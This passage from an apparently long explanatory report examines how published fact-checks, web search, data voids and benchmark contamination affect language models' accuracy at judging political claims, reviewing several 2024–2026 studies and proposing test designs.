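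The flagged claims are called potentially contaminated. The test is about finding evidence on the web, so a claim counts as contaminated if the model already knows the evidence, whether it learned it from a fact-check, an encyclopedia or a news story.

### Results on claims from late 2025

The researchers applied this method to 901 English-language claims from the last three months of 2025, after all the cutoffs that developers had published for the six models. They then asked the models for verdicts on the same claims:

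| Model | Cutoff | Claims flagged | Accuracy, flagged | Accuracy, unflagged | Macro F1, flagged | Macro F1, unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | August 2025 | 17.09% | 61.0% | 52.9% | 0.577 | 0.528 |
| GPT-4o-Mini | October 2023 | 22.97% | 65.2% | 55.6% | 0.564 | 0.468 |
| Gemini-3.0-Pro | January 2025 | 22.86% | 71.4% | 60.9% | 0.611 | 0.525 |
| Gemini-3.0-Flash | January 2025 | 20.09% | 74.6% | 66.8% | 0.612 | 0.499 |
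| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Unknown | 20.31% | 57.9% | 52.9% | 0.548 | 0.526 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Unknown | 29.30% | 74.6% | 63.7% | 0.575 | 0.472 |

Between 17.09% and 29.30% of the claims were flagged, depending on the model. Every model did worse on the unflagged claims, with accuracy 5 to 11 percentage points lower and macro F1 2.22 to 11.34 points lower on a 100-point scale. The declines were statistically significant for four of the models but not for GPT-5.2 or DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-5.2 had only about 150 flagged claims, so even its eight-point drop in accuracy could be due to chance.

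The ranking changed as well. Gemini-3.0-Flash had the highest macro F1 on flagged claims, and GPT-5.2 had the highest on unflagged ones.

All six models reached these verdicts using DEFAME, a program that lets a model search Google and read the top three pages for each query. Their scores, including those on the flagged claims, therefore reflect both what they remembered and what they found.

Previous knowledge may have made the searches more efficient. He et al. examined how two of the models changed their queries. Qwen3.5 switched to a different aspect of the subject an average of 0.89 times per flagged claim and 1.24 times per unflagged claim. Gemini-3.0-Pro averaged 1.22 switches on flagged claims and 1.54 on unflagged ones. They conclude that a model with relevant knowledge can find good evidence without exploring as widely.

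But flagged claims may also be easier to check. A claim about a well-known law is likely to match what a model learned in training, and a search will quickly find reliable pages. The researchers compared the claims' sentence vectors and found the flagged and unflagged groups very similar in topic and style. That comparison doesn't measure the claims' difficulty or verdicts. Claims whose correct verdict is "not enough evidence" are probably flagged less often, because the human article contains fewer solid facts to match, and models may get those claims wrong for other reasons. The accuracy gap could therefore overstate the benefit of having learned the evidence beforehand.

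The flagged shares don't rise with later cutoffs, although one would expect them to if the models were recalling recent rebuttals. GPT-4o-Mini has the oldest known cutoff, yet more of its claims were flagged than GPT-5.2's. Most of this difference comes from METEOR, the measure of wording, and one of the vector measures slightly reverses it. GPT-4o-Mini also extracted the evidence from all the articles, which may have biased the results in favour of its own sentences. The researchers got similar scores when they repeated the extraction with another model, but they report this check for only three of the six models, not including GPT-4o-Mini.

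Qwen3.5 had the most flagged claims and the largest fall in accuracy, but nobody outside its developer knows its training cutoff. He et al. suspect that its training data may include material from as late as the end of 2025. If so, it could have been trained on some of the fact-checks that the test treats as too new.

The models also scored fairly high on claims that were new to them. On the two vector measures, their average scores were 0.53 to 0.60 on the new claims, compared with 0.62 to 0.67 on 491 older claims from AVeriTeC, a test set that ends in October 2020. Two articles about the same claim share names and subject matter, which probably accounts for much of the score in both sets.

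For a stricter test, the researchers kept only the 154 claims that fell below all three thresholds for all six models. Human fact-checkers had refuted 105 of them, supported 19, and found too little evidence on the other 30. Macro F1 ranged from 0.391 for GPT-4o-Mini to 0.559 for DeepSeek-V3.2, and accuracy ranged from 49% to 64%. A model that answered "refuted" every time would have reached 68% accuracy but a macro F1 of only 0.27.

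The models distinguished between the verdicts to some extent, but not well, even with a search engine. The set had only 19 supported claims, so a few different answers could noticeably change the macro F1 scores.

### New claims that old facts can settle

He and colleagues describe four claims that reached all three thresholds for all six models, although the fact-checks appeared in November and December 2025. Two of them are true claims: that Ronald Reagan signed a law in 1986 requiring emergency rooms to treat people regardless of immigration status, and that the English town of Scarborough canceled a New Year's Eve fireworks display in 2022 to avoid distressing a visiting walrus. Because these claims are true, a model can't have judged them correctly by recalling a debunking.

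Another claim was that anyone over 60 in the United Kingdom can get a free television licence for life. This is false. Since 2020, the rules have limited free licences to people over 75 who receive a particular benefit. A model could have learned these rules from a government page, a news report or an earlier rebuttal of the same rumour, and its answer alone wouldn't show which.

The last claim was that Barron Trump, Donald Trump's youngest son, had announced a run for the United States Senate in 2028. The model wrote in its article that he was born on March 20, 2006, and would be 22 at the end of 2028. It concluded that he couldn't serve, because senators must be at least 30. His birth date and the age requirement were widely available long before the claim, which the researchers describe as new.

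If the training data contained no rebuttal of the claim, the model's answer reflects judgment rather than a memorized debunking. The model's argument isn't quite conclusive, since a person could announce a campaign for an office he is too young to hold, but the human fact-checkers used the same reasoning.

It makes sense to exclude this claim from a test of web searching, because a model can handle it without searching, but a test of judgment should include claims like it. A researcher who removed every flagged claim to exclude memorized debunkings would also remove many cases in which a model reasons successfully from what it knows.

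### Old claims that return

The date test can also go wrong in the other direction, by treating an old rumour such as the one about Obama's birthplace as new. A claim that fact-checkers examine after the cutoff may belong to any of these groups:

| Claim | Could the model have learned a rebuttal? | Could it have learned the settling facts? |
|---|---|---|
| Obama was born in Kenya, repeated in a new post | Yes, probably many | Yes |
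| Barron Trump announced a Senate run for 2028 | Probably not | Yes, enough to make it very doubtful |
| A state cut a budget that it adopted after the cutoff | No | No |

A simple date test averages over all three. Accuracy may barely fall in a model that relies heavily on memorized debunkings if many of the later claims are old rumours, and it may fall sharply in a model that hardly relies on such debunkings if most of the later claims are about new budgets and votes.

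*Facts are Harder Than Opinions* tried to separate some of these cases by sorting later claims according to whether the date mattered. The researchers expected models to do better where it didn't, but the difference was very small. GPT-4o judged 83.5% of the date-dependent claims correctly and 81.7% of the others, while GPT-3.5 judged 74.6% and 75.1% correctly. One possible reason is that many false claims about recent events sound false, so a model can often reject them without knowing what happened. The two groups may also have contained different shares of false claims.

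A more direct solution is to search fact-check archives and news reports for earlier rebuttals of each claim fact-checked after the cutoff, and to analyse separately any that had already been rebutted. The results would depend on how similar two claims must be to count as the same, because a loose threshold would treat some new claims as old and a strict one would miss old rumours that had been reworded.

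*No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) adds another check by hiding the names in a claim to see how the model's answers change. Without the name "Obama", a model is less likely to recall a particular debunking. But hiding Barron Trump's name would also stop the model from recalling his birth date, so accuracy could fall because the model lost either a memorized verdict or the facts it needed to judge the claim. The study uses claims from before the cutoff as a control. It separately examines evidence published after a claim, since that evidence can give away the answer to a model that searches.

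Comparing a model's accuracy on claims fact-checked before and after its training data ends can estimate how much accuracy it loses when that data contains nothing about a claim or the events behind it. This requires excluding older claims that have resurfaced, keeping the mix of verdicts the same in both periods, and turning off web search. Determining how much of the loss comes from missing rebuttals and how much from missing news would require comparing claims from the same period that received similar news coverage but different numbers of fact-checks.

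## When the model can search for the fact-check

A chatbot that can search the web doesn't need to remember a fact-check. It can find the article while answering and repeat the verdict, even if the article was published after the model's training data ended. Coverage could therefore raise accuracy through memory or through search, and a test that leaves search on can't separate the two. The 17-point gap in *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation*, for example, could come from either.

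### How coverage could act through search

When a user asks about a claim, the model usually decides first whether to search. If it does, it writes one or more queries, a search engine returns a ranked list of pages, and the model reads some of them before it answers. A fact-check helps only if the model searches, the query brings up the article, and the model reads it and applies the verdict to the claim the user asked about.

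Extra fact-checks mainly give the search engine more chances to return one. Suppose each fact-check of a claim has a probability *p* of being among the pages the model reads. If these chances were independent, the probability of finding at least one of *n* fact-checks would be:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 40%, the model finds a rebuttal 40% of the time when there is one fact-check, 78% when there are three, and more than 99% when there are ten. Accuracy would climb quickly over the first few fact-checks and then flatten.

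In practice, the chances aren't independent, because a badly worded query can miss all ten articles at once. More fact-checks also don't help if the model never searches. The curve could therefore flatten well below 100%.

A single fact-check probably helps a model more when the model can search for it than when it has to recall it from training. The training experiments suggest that a model may learn little from one article, whereas a search needs to find only one. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, Bothell, told NPR that a chatbot had found and summarized for him the only existing debunking of some conspiracy theories, which was in Turkish. This is an anecdote, but it shows that one rebuttal can be enough, even in another language.

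Researchers who want to measure memory have to switch search off and report that they did. If they leave it on, they need to record the queries, the pages that came back and the links in the answer as well as the setting, because many chatbots decide when to search. Without these records, they can't tell whether a correct verdict came from training, from a fact-check the model had just read, or from some other page.

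### A test in which every claim had a fact-check

DeVerna and colleagues used the same claims to test models working from memory, with search, and with fact-checks supplied. They gave 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek claims that PolitiFact had rated between 2007 and October 2024. The main comparison covers 6,137 claims, all with a fact-check published on PolitiFact's website. The models could choose any of PolitiFact's six ratings or answer "not enough information".

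All the models answered without supplied evidence, though four could search the web. In a separate condition, the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's articles. GPT-3.5 wrote the summaries, and the researchers added PolitiFact's verdict to the end of each and stored the 24,451 usable ones in a database. For each test claim, a program compared sentence vectors to find the three, six or nine most similar summaries and added them to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The summary of the right article was among the top three 96% of the time and the top six 98% of the time.

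Here are the macro F1 scores of the models that the researchers tested both with and without search, using six summaries where they supplied any:

| Model | From memory | With search | With summaries | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

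From memory, the standard models scored between 0.14 and 0.32. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, did little better. The best, OpenAI's o1, reached 0.38. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored slightly lower than its standard version.

Web search raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 27% to 77%, while both Gemini models did slightly worse with it. DeVerna and colleagues describe the gains from search as moderate, but that description averages these two very different results. OpenAI's models with search are separate releases from those without it, so other changes could account for a small part of their improvement.

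Supplying the summaries raised macro F1 by an average of 233%, more than tripling it. GPT-4o had the highest score of the standard models, 0.90, and adding search to the summaries raised that to 0.92, the best result overall. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes the 233% as a gain in accuracy, but it is a gain in macro F1. The gain is so large partly because most models started with such low scores. The same summaries improved the score of GPT-4o with search by only 21%.

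This condition tests reading more than judgment, since the prompt nearly always contained PolitiFact's own verdict on the claim. Even so, some models struggled to give the right verdict. Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, never scored above 0.44. GPT-4o mini did worse with both search and summaries than with summaries alone, perhaps because the extra pages distracted it.

### What a low score on six ratings means

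PolitiFact published most of these fact-checks years before the models came out, so the models had plenty of opportunity to learn from them. Yet their scores from memory show that coverage doesn't guarantee recall of the exact verdict. A model that always answered "False" would have been right about 31% of the time, more often than GPT-4o working from memory. GPT-4o did distinguish somewhat between the ratings, since its macro F1 was 0.26, compared with 0.08 for always answering "False".

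The score treats "False" and "True" as equally wrong for a story that PolitiFact rated Pants on Fire, so these results don't show how often the models mistook a false claim for a true one. A model may have learned from dozens of articles that a story is false without learning which rating PolitiFact gave it.

This kind of error was common even in the best set-up. With both search and summaries, GPT-4o missed 36% of the Pants on Fire claims. Judging by the published scores for each rating, it labelled most of those "False". A user who asked whether to believe a claim mislabelled this way would still have learned that it was false.

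Reducing the scale to true and false creates a different problem. Answering from memory, Llama 3.2 3B chose "Mostly False" for roughly 70% of all claims. On a two-way scale, it would get most of the false claims right, largely because it favors that label. DeVerna and colleagues don't report a two-way score for the 15 models, which prevents a direct comparison with studies that count how often a model rejects a falsehood.

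The study also can't show whether accuracy rises with the number of rebuttals, because every claim had at least one fact-check and the researchers didn't count how many other organizations had checked it. When they compared claims by year, scores changed little over time, while access to the summaries made a large difference in every period.

### How often search led to the matching article

With search, GPT-4o linked to the PolitiFact article on the exact claim in 46% of its answers, and the smaller GPT-4o mini in 44%. A little under two-thirds of each model's answers contained any link, so answers with links usually included the matching fact-check. Gemini 2.0 Flash included a link in only 14 of its 6,137 answers, and the Thinking version in none. DeVerna and colleagues suggest that the Gemini models had trouble retrieving useful pages, which would explain why search didn't help them.

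Were the models more accurate when they linked to the matching article? The researchers don't break down accuracy in this way, but the overall figures set limits. Suppose GPT-4o was right every time it linked to the article. Its accuracy on the remaining 54% of claims would then be:

(0.77 − 0.46) / 0.54 ≈ 57%

When the model didn't link to the matching article, it was right at least 57% of the time, about twice as often as GPT-4o working from memory. This is a minimum because it is calculated as if every answer with the link was right. Answers that linked to the article therefore can't account for the whole gain. The model may have read the article without citing it, found the verdict on another site, or used other evidence.

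For GPT-4o mini, the same calculation gives a minimum of about 30%, close to its 27% from memory. All of its improvement could have come from answers that linked to the matching fact-check, but the claims whose articles were easy to find may have been better known and easier to judge even without them.

PolitiFact was cited most often, and FactCheck.org, Snopes and Wikipedia also ranked high. When several organizations check a claim, a model may therefore find the verdict even if it misses one of the articles. The cited sites had high reliability ratings, but their audiences leaned left. The researchers measured this lean from the party affiliation of people who shared links to each site on Twitter, so this measure doesn't show that the articles were biased.

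Fact-checking sites were at least as prominent in the answers of later chatbots. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat on 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked. They required every chatbot to search, and they reworded the claims so that a search was less likely to simply return the original article. Each claim appeared in six prompts, three from a user who wanted to check it and three from a user who already believed it.

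| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Perplexity | Qwen Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers citing a fact-checking site | 89.2% | 89.5% | 80.0% | 63.0% |
| Answers citing a disinformation site | 14% | 15% | 3.5% | 4% |
| Statements with credible support, U.S. politics | 81.3% | 79.9% | 86.2% | 77.3% |
| Statements with credible support, local claims | 65.6% | 63.9% | 66.8% | 52.8% |

The shares in the first row are much higher than the 44% to 46% in the earlier study, but they count any page from a fact-checking site, even one about a different claim. The chatbots also had to search, whereas DeVerna and colleagues used the default settings.

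For the last two rows, the researchers split each answer into separate factual statements and had another language model judge whether credible cited pages supported them. Support was weaker for local claims with all four chatbots, perhaps because there was less reliable material to find, as one would expect for a claim like the one about the state road budget. However, the credibility ratings came mainly from a database of about 8,000 websites, and small local outlets are more likely to be missing from it. A statement supported only by an accurate but unrated local newspaper would not have counted as credibly supported.

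The wording of the question made a small difference. GPT-4o drew 2.7% of its sources from low-credibility sites when the user seemed to believe the claim and 1.8% when the user wanted to check it. Perplexity's figures hardly changed.

The study measures which sources the chatbots used and whether those sources supported their statements, but not whether the chatbots reached the right verdict. A chatbot could cite a disinformation site only to warn against it, or cite a good fact-check and misread it.

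### Newer chatbots and recent falsehoods

The models that DeVerna and colleagues tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and search has improved since then. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that many current chatbots with search answer factual questions about same-day news with 94% to 96% accuracy. Most of the errors began with the search, when the chatbot either missed the relevant report or found one on a related subject and correctly answered a different question. Chatbots did worse in Hindi, which the researchers attribute to the search systems rather than the models.

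Factual questions about the news are easier for models than doubtful political claims, because a news report often states the answer outright. Even with access to Google, for instance, the newer models tested by He and colleagues were only 53% to 67% accurate on claims whose evidence they didn't seem to know already.

NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots on 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them had spread since December 2025. The researchers wrote a neutral question about whether each event had happened and a leading question that assumed it had. After Russia shelled a historic monastery in Ukraine, for example, the leading question was why Ukraine had bombed it. In mid-July 2026, NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access.

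An answer counted as a debunking only if it did all of the following:

- It began with a direct and accurate answer, or challenged the false assumption.
- It accurately analysed the claim or its sources at some point.
- It reached the correct conclusion.

About three-quarters of the 180 answers met this standard. NPR counted mixed answers as failures. In one of these, Meta AI attributed a claim about Ukrainian soldiers overstaying in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The answer didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that Meta AI couldn't find official confirmation. A Google spokesperson objected that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and that such queries are rare.

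The overall figure is uncertain because it is based on only 15 narratives. If all 12 answers about each narrative agreed, the 95% margin of error could be as wide as 22 percentage points either way.

The narratives were so recent that the chatbots probably relied heavily on search. NewsGuard had written a fact-check of each one, but the chatbots may not have been able to read it. NPR didn't check whether the chatbots did better on narratives that more organizations had rebutted. Its results show that chatbots can often reject new falsehoods, but not how much of that success depends on published fact-checks.

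Google's AI-written search summaries debunked most of the narratives, while Microsoft Bing's usually didn't, even though both had access to the same web. The chatbots also did better than ordinary search results. They were less likely to leave a narrative entirely unchallenged than search engines were to return a first page where every relevant link repeated it uncritically.

The best evidence that one new fact-check can change an answer comes from Full Fact, which tested models on claims before and after publishing its own articles about them. Grok and one of the Gemini models cited those articles when they corrected their answers about a fake image of burning ambulances and a supposed confrontation between the British commentator Katie Hopkins and Muslim MPs. The citations make it much more likely that the fact-checks caused the corrections, since chance or an unrelated report wouldn't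 explain why the models cited Full Fact.

The results are also harder to apply to everyday use because Full Fact queried the models through developer APIs. OpenAI objected that this isn't the normal ChatGPT experience, and that some prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images or videos themselves. Full Fact doesn't state how many questions it asked, so readers can't calculate an error rate from its list of errors.

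A correction can also introduce a new mistake. Grok first claimed that Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, had said the United Kingdom had "lost its moral compass". After Full Fact published its article, Grok dropped this claim but denied that Mamdani was the mayor.

### When search finds mostly unreliable pages

When no one has fact-checked a false story, the sites spreading it may be the only ones that discuss it, so a model that searches may read the false story itself. Search could therefore make a model less accurate on some unchecked claims, even as it helps with checked ones. Without search, a lack of coverage only means that the model had no fact-check to learn from.

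This is the danger of data voids, an idea that researchers first applied to ordinary search engines. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) points out that models are especially likely to search when a subject is too obscure to have appeared in their training data. Models therefore depend most on the web for subjects that it covers poorly.

Full Fact found a possible example when it asked whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London, Sadiq Khan, over the city's priorities. One Gemini model correctly answered that there were no such reports, but falsely added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and raised concerns about Khan's policies. The links the model gave as evidence led to fake news articles.

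According to NPR, a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. The hypothesis predicts a similar relationship between coverage and accuracy, but NPR doesn't report the effect size or how Wack measured the sources. Reliable sources include ordinary news reports as well as fact-checks, so the finding doesn't isolate the effect of rebuttals. Subjects with few reliable sources also tend to be obscure, and models may know less about them to begin with.

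*LLMs grooming or data voids?* attributes links to the pro-Kremlin Pravda network to the same scarcity. But its results for individual chatbots show that Pravda links and wrong answers don't always occur together. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim but never linked to a Pravda site. Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers with Pravda links but rarely supported the false claims. Data voids may explain which pages Copilot found, but they don't explain most of the wrong answers, at least not through visible links to Pravda.

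Links to poor sources can still mislead readers. Of the answers that linked to Pravda without supporting the false claim, ten described the reports as conflicting, which gives an invented story more credit than it deserves. Only one explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation.

Researchers disagree about whether propagandists fill these gaps on purpose. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, attributes some of the errors to deliberate attempts to corrupt AI systems. Alyukov and colleagues think the Pravda network wasn't targeting gaps, because it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject. Either way, a clear fact-check could help by giving the search engine a better source to return.

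The problem may be worse in smaller languages. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) found little or no trustworthy Icelandic material for many questions about a contested referendum in Iceland. A claim in Icelandic could easily have no rebuttal in the language the model searches in.

A rebuttal count of zero doesn't always mean a data void, though. A search might find the state's published budget and settle the road budget claim, but no such document exists for an invented story about a minister's secret villa. Search could help considerably with one unchecked claim and do harm with another, and these effects might cancel out in a study that averages over all unchecked claims.

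## Testing models on claims nobody has fact-checked

To test a model's judgment, researchers should use claims that nobody has publicly rebutted. They need a verdict on each claim to score the answers, which they can work out themselves. But if they publish the verdicts, later models may learn them in training, and a model that can search the web may find them immediately.

In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), researchers at Lenz, a company that runs a fact-checking platform, gave five models with web search 1,000 claims that users had submitted to the platform. They blocked Lenz's site from the search results for four of the models, but the fifth had no such setting. Lenz still appeared among the sources in 39 of the 5,000 answers, and in 10 of those the model cited Lenz's own verdict on the claim it was judging.

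Researchers can try to avoid this by having experts check obscure claims privately, deriving claims from official data, altering a famous claim so that the memorized verdict becomes wrong, or inventing claims.

### Private checks by experts

The most direct method is to collect obscure political claims, have fact-checkers investigate them, and keep the verdicts private until the models have answered. For example, to check a claim about a state's road budget, a fact-checker would compare the relevant budgets and record a verdict.

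This method uses claims exactly as politicians made them, including the vague wording and selective figures that make many of them hard to judge. Researchers could also take every checkable claim from a sample of town meetings, instead of picking the suspicious ones, to get a realistic mix of true and false claims.

The main problem is the time needed to check the claims. A sample of 400 claims would give a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. Two people should check each claim independently, since professional fact-checkers often disagree. If each check takes a day, that comes to 800 working days, or more than three years of work for one person. Some claims would also remain unsettled because the state hasn't published the figures, and dropping them would make the test easier than real life.

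No published study appears to have tested models on political claims in this way. Xu and Yan (2025) used an easier variation in *TripleFact*. They had a model turn posts on X into 157 claims, recorded other models' verdicts on them, and waited several days for fact-checkers to settle the correct answers. The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, judged 88% of the claims correctly when given ten web pages for each. The delay reduces the chance that a model has had access to a fact-check of the claim, but the method can only score claims that fact-checkers eventually take up, which excludes the one about the road budget.

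Secrecy also keeps outsiders from checking the verdicts for mistakes. Researchers could release the verdicts after the test, but they would then need new claims for the next generation of models.

### Why agreement between models can't replace a verdict

Lenz's researchers had no independent verdicts on the claims, so they measured how often the models agreed with each other. Each model chose one of five verdicts, ranging from True to False. Every model gave a usable answer on 997 claims, and at least one model disagreed with the others on 63% of them. On 23%, the two most distant verdicts were at least two categories apart, such as True and Mixed. The figures for the 173 political claims were similar, at 66% and 25%.

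The rate at which models disagree can be very different from their error rate. Suppose five models are each wrong about 20 of 100 claims. If they all make the same mistakes on the same 20 claims, their disagreement rate is 0%. If each model is wrong about a different 20, they disagree on every claim, and the rate is 100%.

Because the models share much of their training text, they are quite likely to make the same mistakes, and their agreement can make a wrong answer look reliable.

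Disagreement does set a minimum for the number of errors, provided that only one of the five verdicts is correct for each claim. If four models say True and one says Mixed, at least one of them must be wrong. Here is the calculation for Lenz's data:

| How the five verdicts divided | Claims | Fewest possible errors per claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five agreed | 365 | 0 | 0 |
| Four agreed | 246 | 1 | 246 |
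| Three agreed | 274 | 2 | 548 |
| No more than two agreed | 112 | 3 | 336 |

The models made at least 1,130 errors in 4,985 verdicts, or 23%, so their average accuracy was at most about 77%. This counts "Mostly True" as an error when the best answer is "True", a difference few users would mind. The data don't set a useful minimum for accuracy, because the models could also have been wrong about claims on which they all agreed. The researchers acknowledge that they can't measure accuracy without knowing the correct verdicts.

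Lenz's researchers chose recent claims to reduce the chance that the models had learned about them in training, but other organizations may have checked some of the claims.

### Claims built from official data

Official data provide a much cheaper source of verdicts. A computer can calculate the answer to a question from a government table, and a writer or a language model can turn that answer into true and false claims. Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues (2026), in *CLAIMDB*, did this on a large scale with 80 databases:

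1. They started with about 11,000 questions from BIRD, a collection that pairs questions about databases with the computer code that answers them.
2. They kept about 6,500 questions that require combining many records, for example to find an average or a ranking.
3. They ran the code to get each answer.
4. They had GPT-5 write claims that the answer supports, claims that it contradicts, and claims that the database can't settle.
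5. They had three models from other companies review every claim, and discarded any that even one of the three considered faulty. This removed about 14% of the claims.

The result was 53,368 claims. One true claim lists the five California cities with the lowest school enrolment, from Coulterville to Hyampom. A claim that most families in Hyampom choose homeschooling belongs to the third group, because the database has no data on homeschooling.

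Theologitis and colleagues then tested 30 models on about 1,000 claims, divided equally between the three groups. The models could query the relevant database up to 20 times per claim. None of them exceeded 83% accuracy, and 17 scored below 55%. These are the three best models and one of the weaker ones:

| Model | Accuracy | Supported claims right | Contradicted claims right | Unsettled claims right |
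|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 82.7% | 75.4% | 95.2% | 77.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 79.6% | 95.2% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.1% | 79.9% | 93.4% | 67.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.1% | 30.6% | 31.1% | 94.0% |

The best models caught nearly all the false claims but also rejected many true ones. GPT-5 mini got about a quarter of the supported claims wrong, almost always by judging them false rather than answering that the database had too little information. A test of only false claims would have put its accuracy at 95% and missed this weakness. Qwen3 8B instead answered "not enough information" to most claims, including those the database could settle.

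The tests included only smaller commercial models and open models with fewer than 70 billion parameters, so the strongest models may exceed 83%.

GPT-5 mini's accuracy fell to 36.7% when it couldn't query the database, barely above the 33% it would get by guessing. Theologitis and colleagues take this as a sign that the models hadn't memorized the answers. The claims therefore seem well suited to testing a model's judgment about how to use the right data once it has them. They don't test whether it can find the data, which a chatbot would have to do first to answer a question about the road budget.

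Political claims often rest on data of this kind. Theologitis and colleagues cite Donald Trump's statement in August 2025 that Washington, D.C., had 41 homicides per 100,000 people, more than anywhere else he could find. A single file of police records covers the city's crimes. They point to about ten tables of official price data for checking Joe Biden's 2023 claim about falling inflation.

But very little of ClaimDB is political. Only three of its 80 databases come under "Governance", and they cover crime in Chicago, shootings and legislators. None of the three appears in the test. All the test claims come from one part of BIRD that other researchers had already corrected. *DFIN-SQL* (2024) lists that part's 11 databases, which include Formula 1 racing, card games and superheroes. The California schools database is the closest to public policy. The 83% figure is therefore weak evidence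 of how well models judge political claims.

A researcher could apply the same method to state budgets, crime statistics and voting records. It would easily produce hundreds of claims like the one about the road budget, half of them true, on subjects too minor for any fact-checker to cover. It would work less well for claims that are accurate but misleading, because a fact-checker can rate a claim Half True even when its figure matches the table.

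Rewording a question as a claim can also change its meaning. In the example about California cities, the original question covered grades 1 to 12, but the claim refers to "K-12" enrolment, which normally includes kindergarten. This small difference could alter a ranking and make the official verdict wrong. Databases also go out of date, so a claim should state the year it refers to.

### Altering a famous claim

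Another option is to edit a heavily rebutted claim until it is true. A model that has only memorized that the story is false will then wrongly label the edited claim false. This takes little work because the published fact-checks usually contain the correct figure.

Take the invented claim that Governor Lane's budget closed 40 rural hospitals. Suppose that 20 organizations have now rebutted it, all reporting that the budget closed four. The state had 80 rural hospitals before the cuts, a figure that appears in health department reports but not in the fact-checks. A researcher could turn web search off and ask a model about these versions in separate conversations:

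- **Original:** the budget closed 40 rural hospitals (false).
- **Corrected:** it closed four (true).
- **Wrong in a new way:** it closed 12 (false).
- **Calculated:** it closed one in 20 of the state's rural hospitals (true, because four is one-twentieth of 80).

The combination of answers is more informative than any one of them:

| 40 | Four | 12 | One in 20 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
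| False | False | False | False | The model remembers that the story is false, or calls most claims false |
| False | True | True | True | It rejects the debunked number and accepts anything more moderate |
| False | True | False | False | It remembers the correct number but can't use it in a calculation |
| False | True | False | True | It combines the correct number with another fact |

The first row suggests that the model's correct answer on the original claim was repeated from a memorized debunking. The clearest sign would be a reply to the corrected version such as "False. Fact-checkers found that the budget closed only four hospitals." Here the model repeats the old verdict even though its explanation confirms the corrected claim.

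The last row is the best evidence of judgment. The model can't have memorized a debunking of the calculated version, because that version is true and nobody has rebutted it. A reply that mentions four closures out of 80 hospitals would be further evidence, although a model's explanation doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

The third row is harder to interpret. Nobody has rebutted the corrected version, so a correct verdict of "true" counts as judgment. But the model may have learned the number four from the fact-checks, in which case its success is little evidence of how it would handle a budget that no fact-checker had examined. The calculated version reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the model still needs to know how many hospitals closed.

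The false claim that 12 hospitals closed matters because the corrected figure, four, is more believable. A model that judges claims by plausibility would accept four, but it would probably accept 12 as well.

One set of answers could easily be due to chance, so a test would need many claims. It would also need true claims on unchecked subjects to show how often the model calls true claims false in general. Suppose the model wrongly rejects 40% of the corrected claims, but only 15% of equally plausible true claims unrelated to any famous falsehood. Remembered verdicts would then probably explain much of the 25-point difference.

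Small changes to a famous claim can cause other mistakes. A model may assume that the user has misquoted the claim and answer the original instead. That would be an error, but it wouldn't show that the model can't judge the facts. Researchers also have to confirm that the corrected claim is true in every detail. "The budget closed four hospitals" would be wrong if one of the closures was already planned before the budget.

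### Changing the names

Xu and Yan instead replaced the names in claims from LIAR2, a widely used set of fact-checked political statements, and kept the original verdicts. They used GPT-4o mini to replace real people and organizations with fictional ones and add a short description of each. For example, "Pfizer suppressed reports of vaccine side effects" became a claim about "VaxGen", which the description identified as a pharmaceutical company. If a model recognizes claims by the names in them, its accuracy should fall on the altered claims.

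The changes in accuracy were small, ranging from −9.8 to +3.1 percentage points across 17 models, one of them tested at three settings. Accuracy fell in 11 of the 19 tests and rose in eight.

This may only mean that the models had memorized few exact verdicts to begin with. They rated just 14% to 34% of the renamed claims correctly, which suggests that they were choosing from LIAR2's six ratings. DeVerna and colleagues found similarly low accuracy when models had to recall PolitiFact's exact ratings.

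The method can detect heavy memorization. Xu and Yan deliberately trained GPT-4o mini on the test claims and their verdicts. In the most extreme case, the model was 18 points less accurate on the renamed claims than on the originals. Before this training, it had been three points more accurate on the renamed claims.

The method also has a more basic problem. The claim about Pfizer is true or false because of what Pfizer did, but VaxGen exists in the invented world only as a name and a one-line description, so nothing there settles whether it suppressed any reports. The original verdict therefore doesn't carry over to VaxGen, and "can't tell" is a reasonable answer from a model.

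Renaming can also leave a claim recognizable. In one of Xu and Yan's examples, three "healers" at the same medical centre die suddenly after it requires a fourth "Zeta-19" vaccine. Anyone who knows the rumour about COVID-19 vaccines would recognize it. The added description also calls Zeta-19 a vaccine, although the name replaced that of a disease. About 15% of GPT-4o mini's changes needed correction. A stronger model, o3-mini, got nearly all of them right.

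### Inventing claims from scratch

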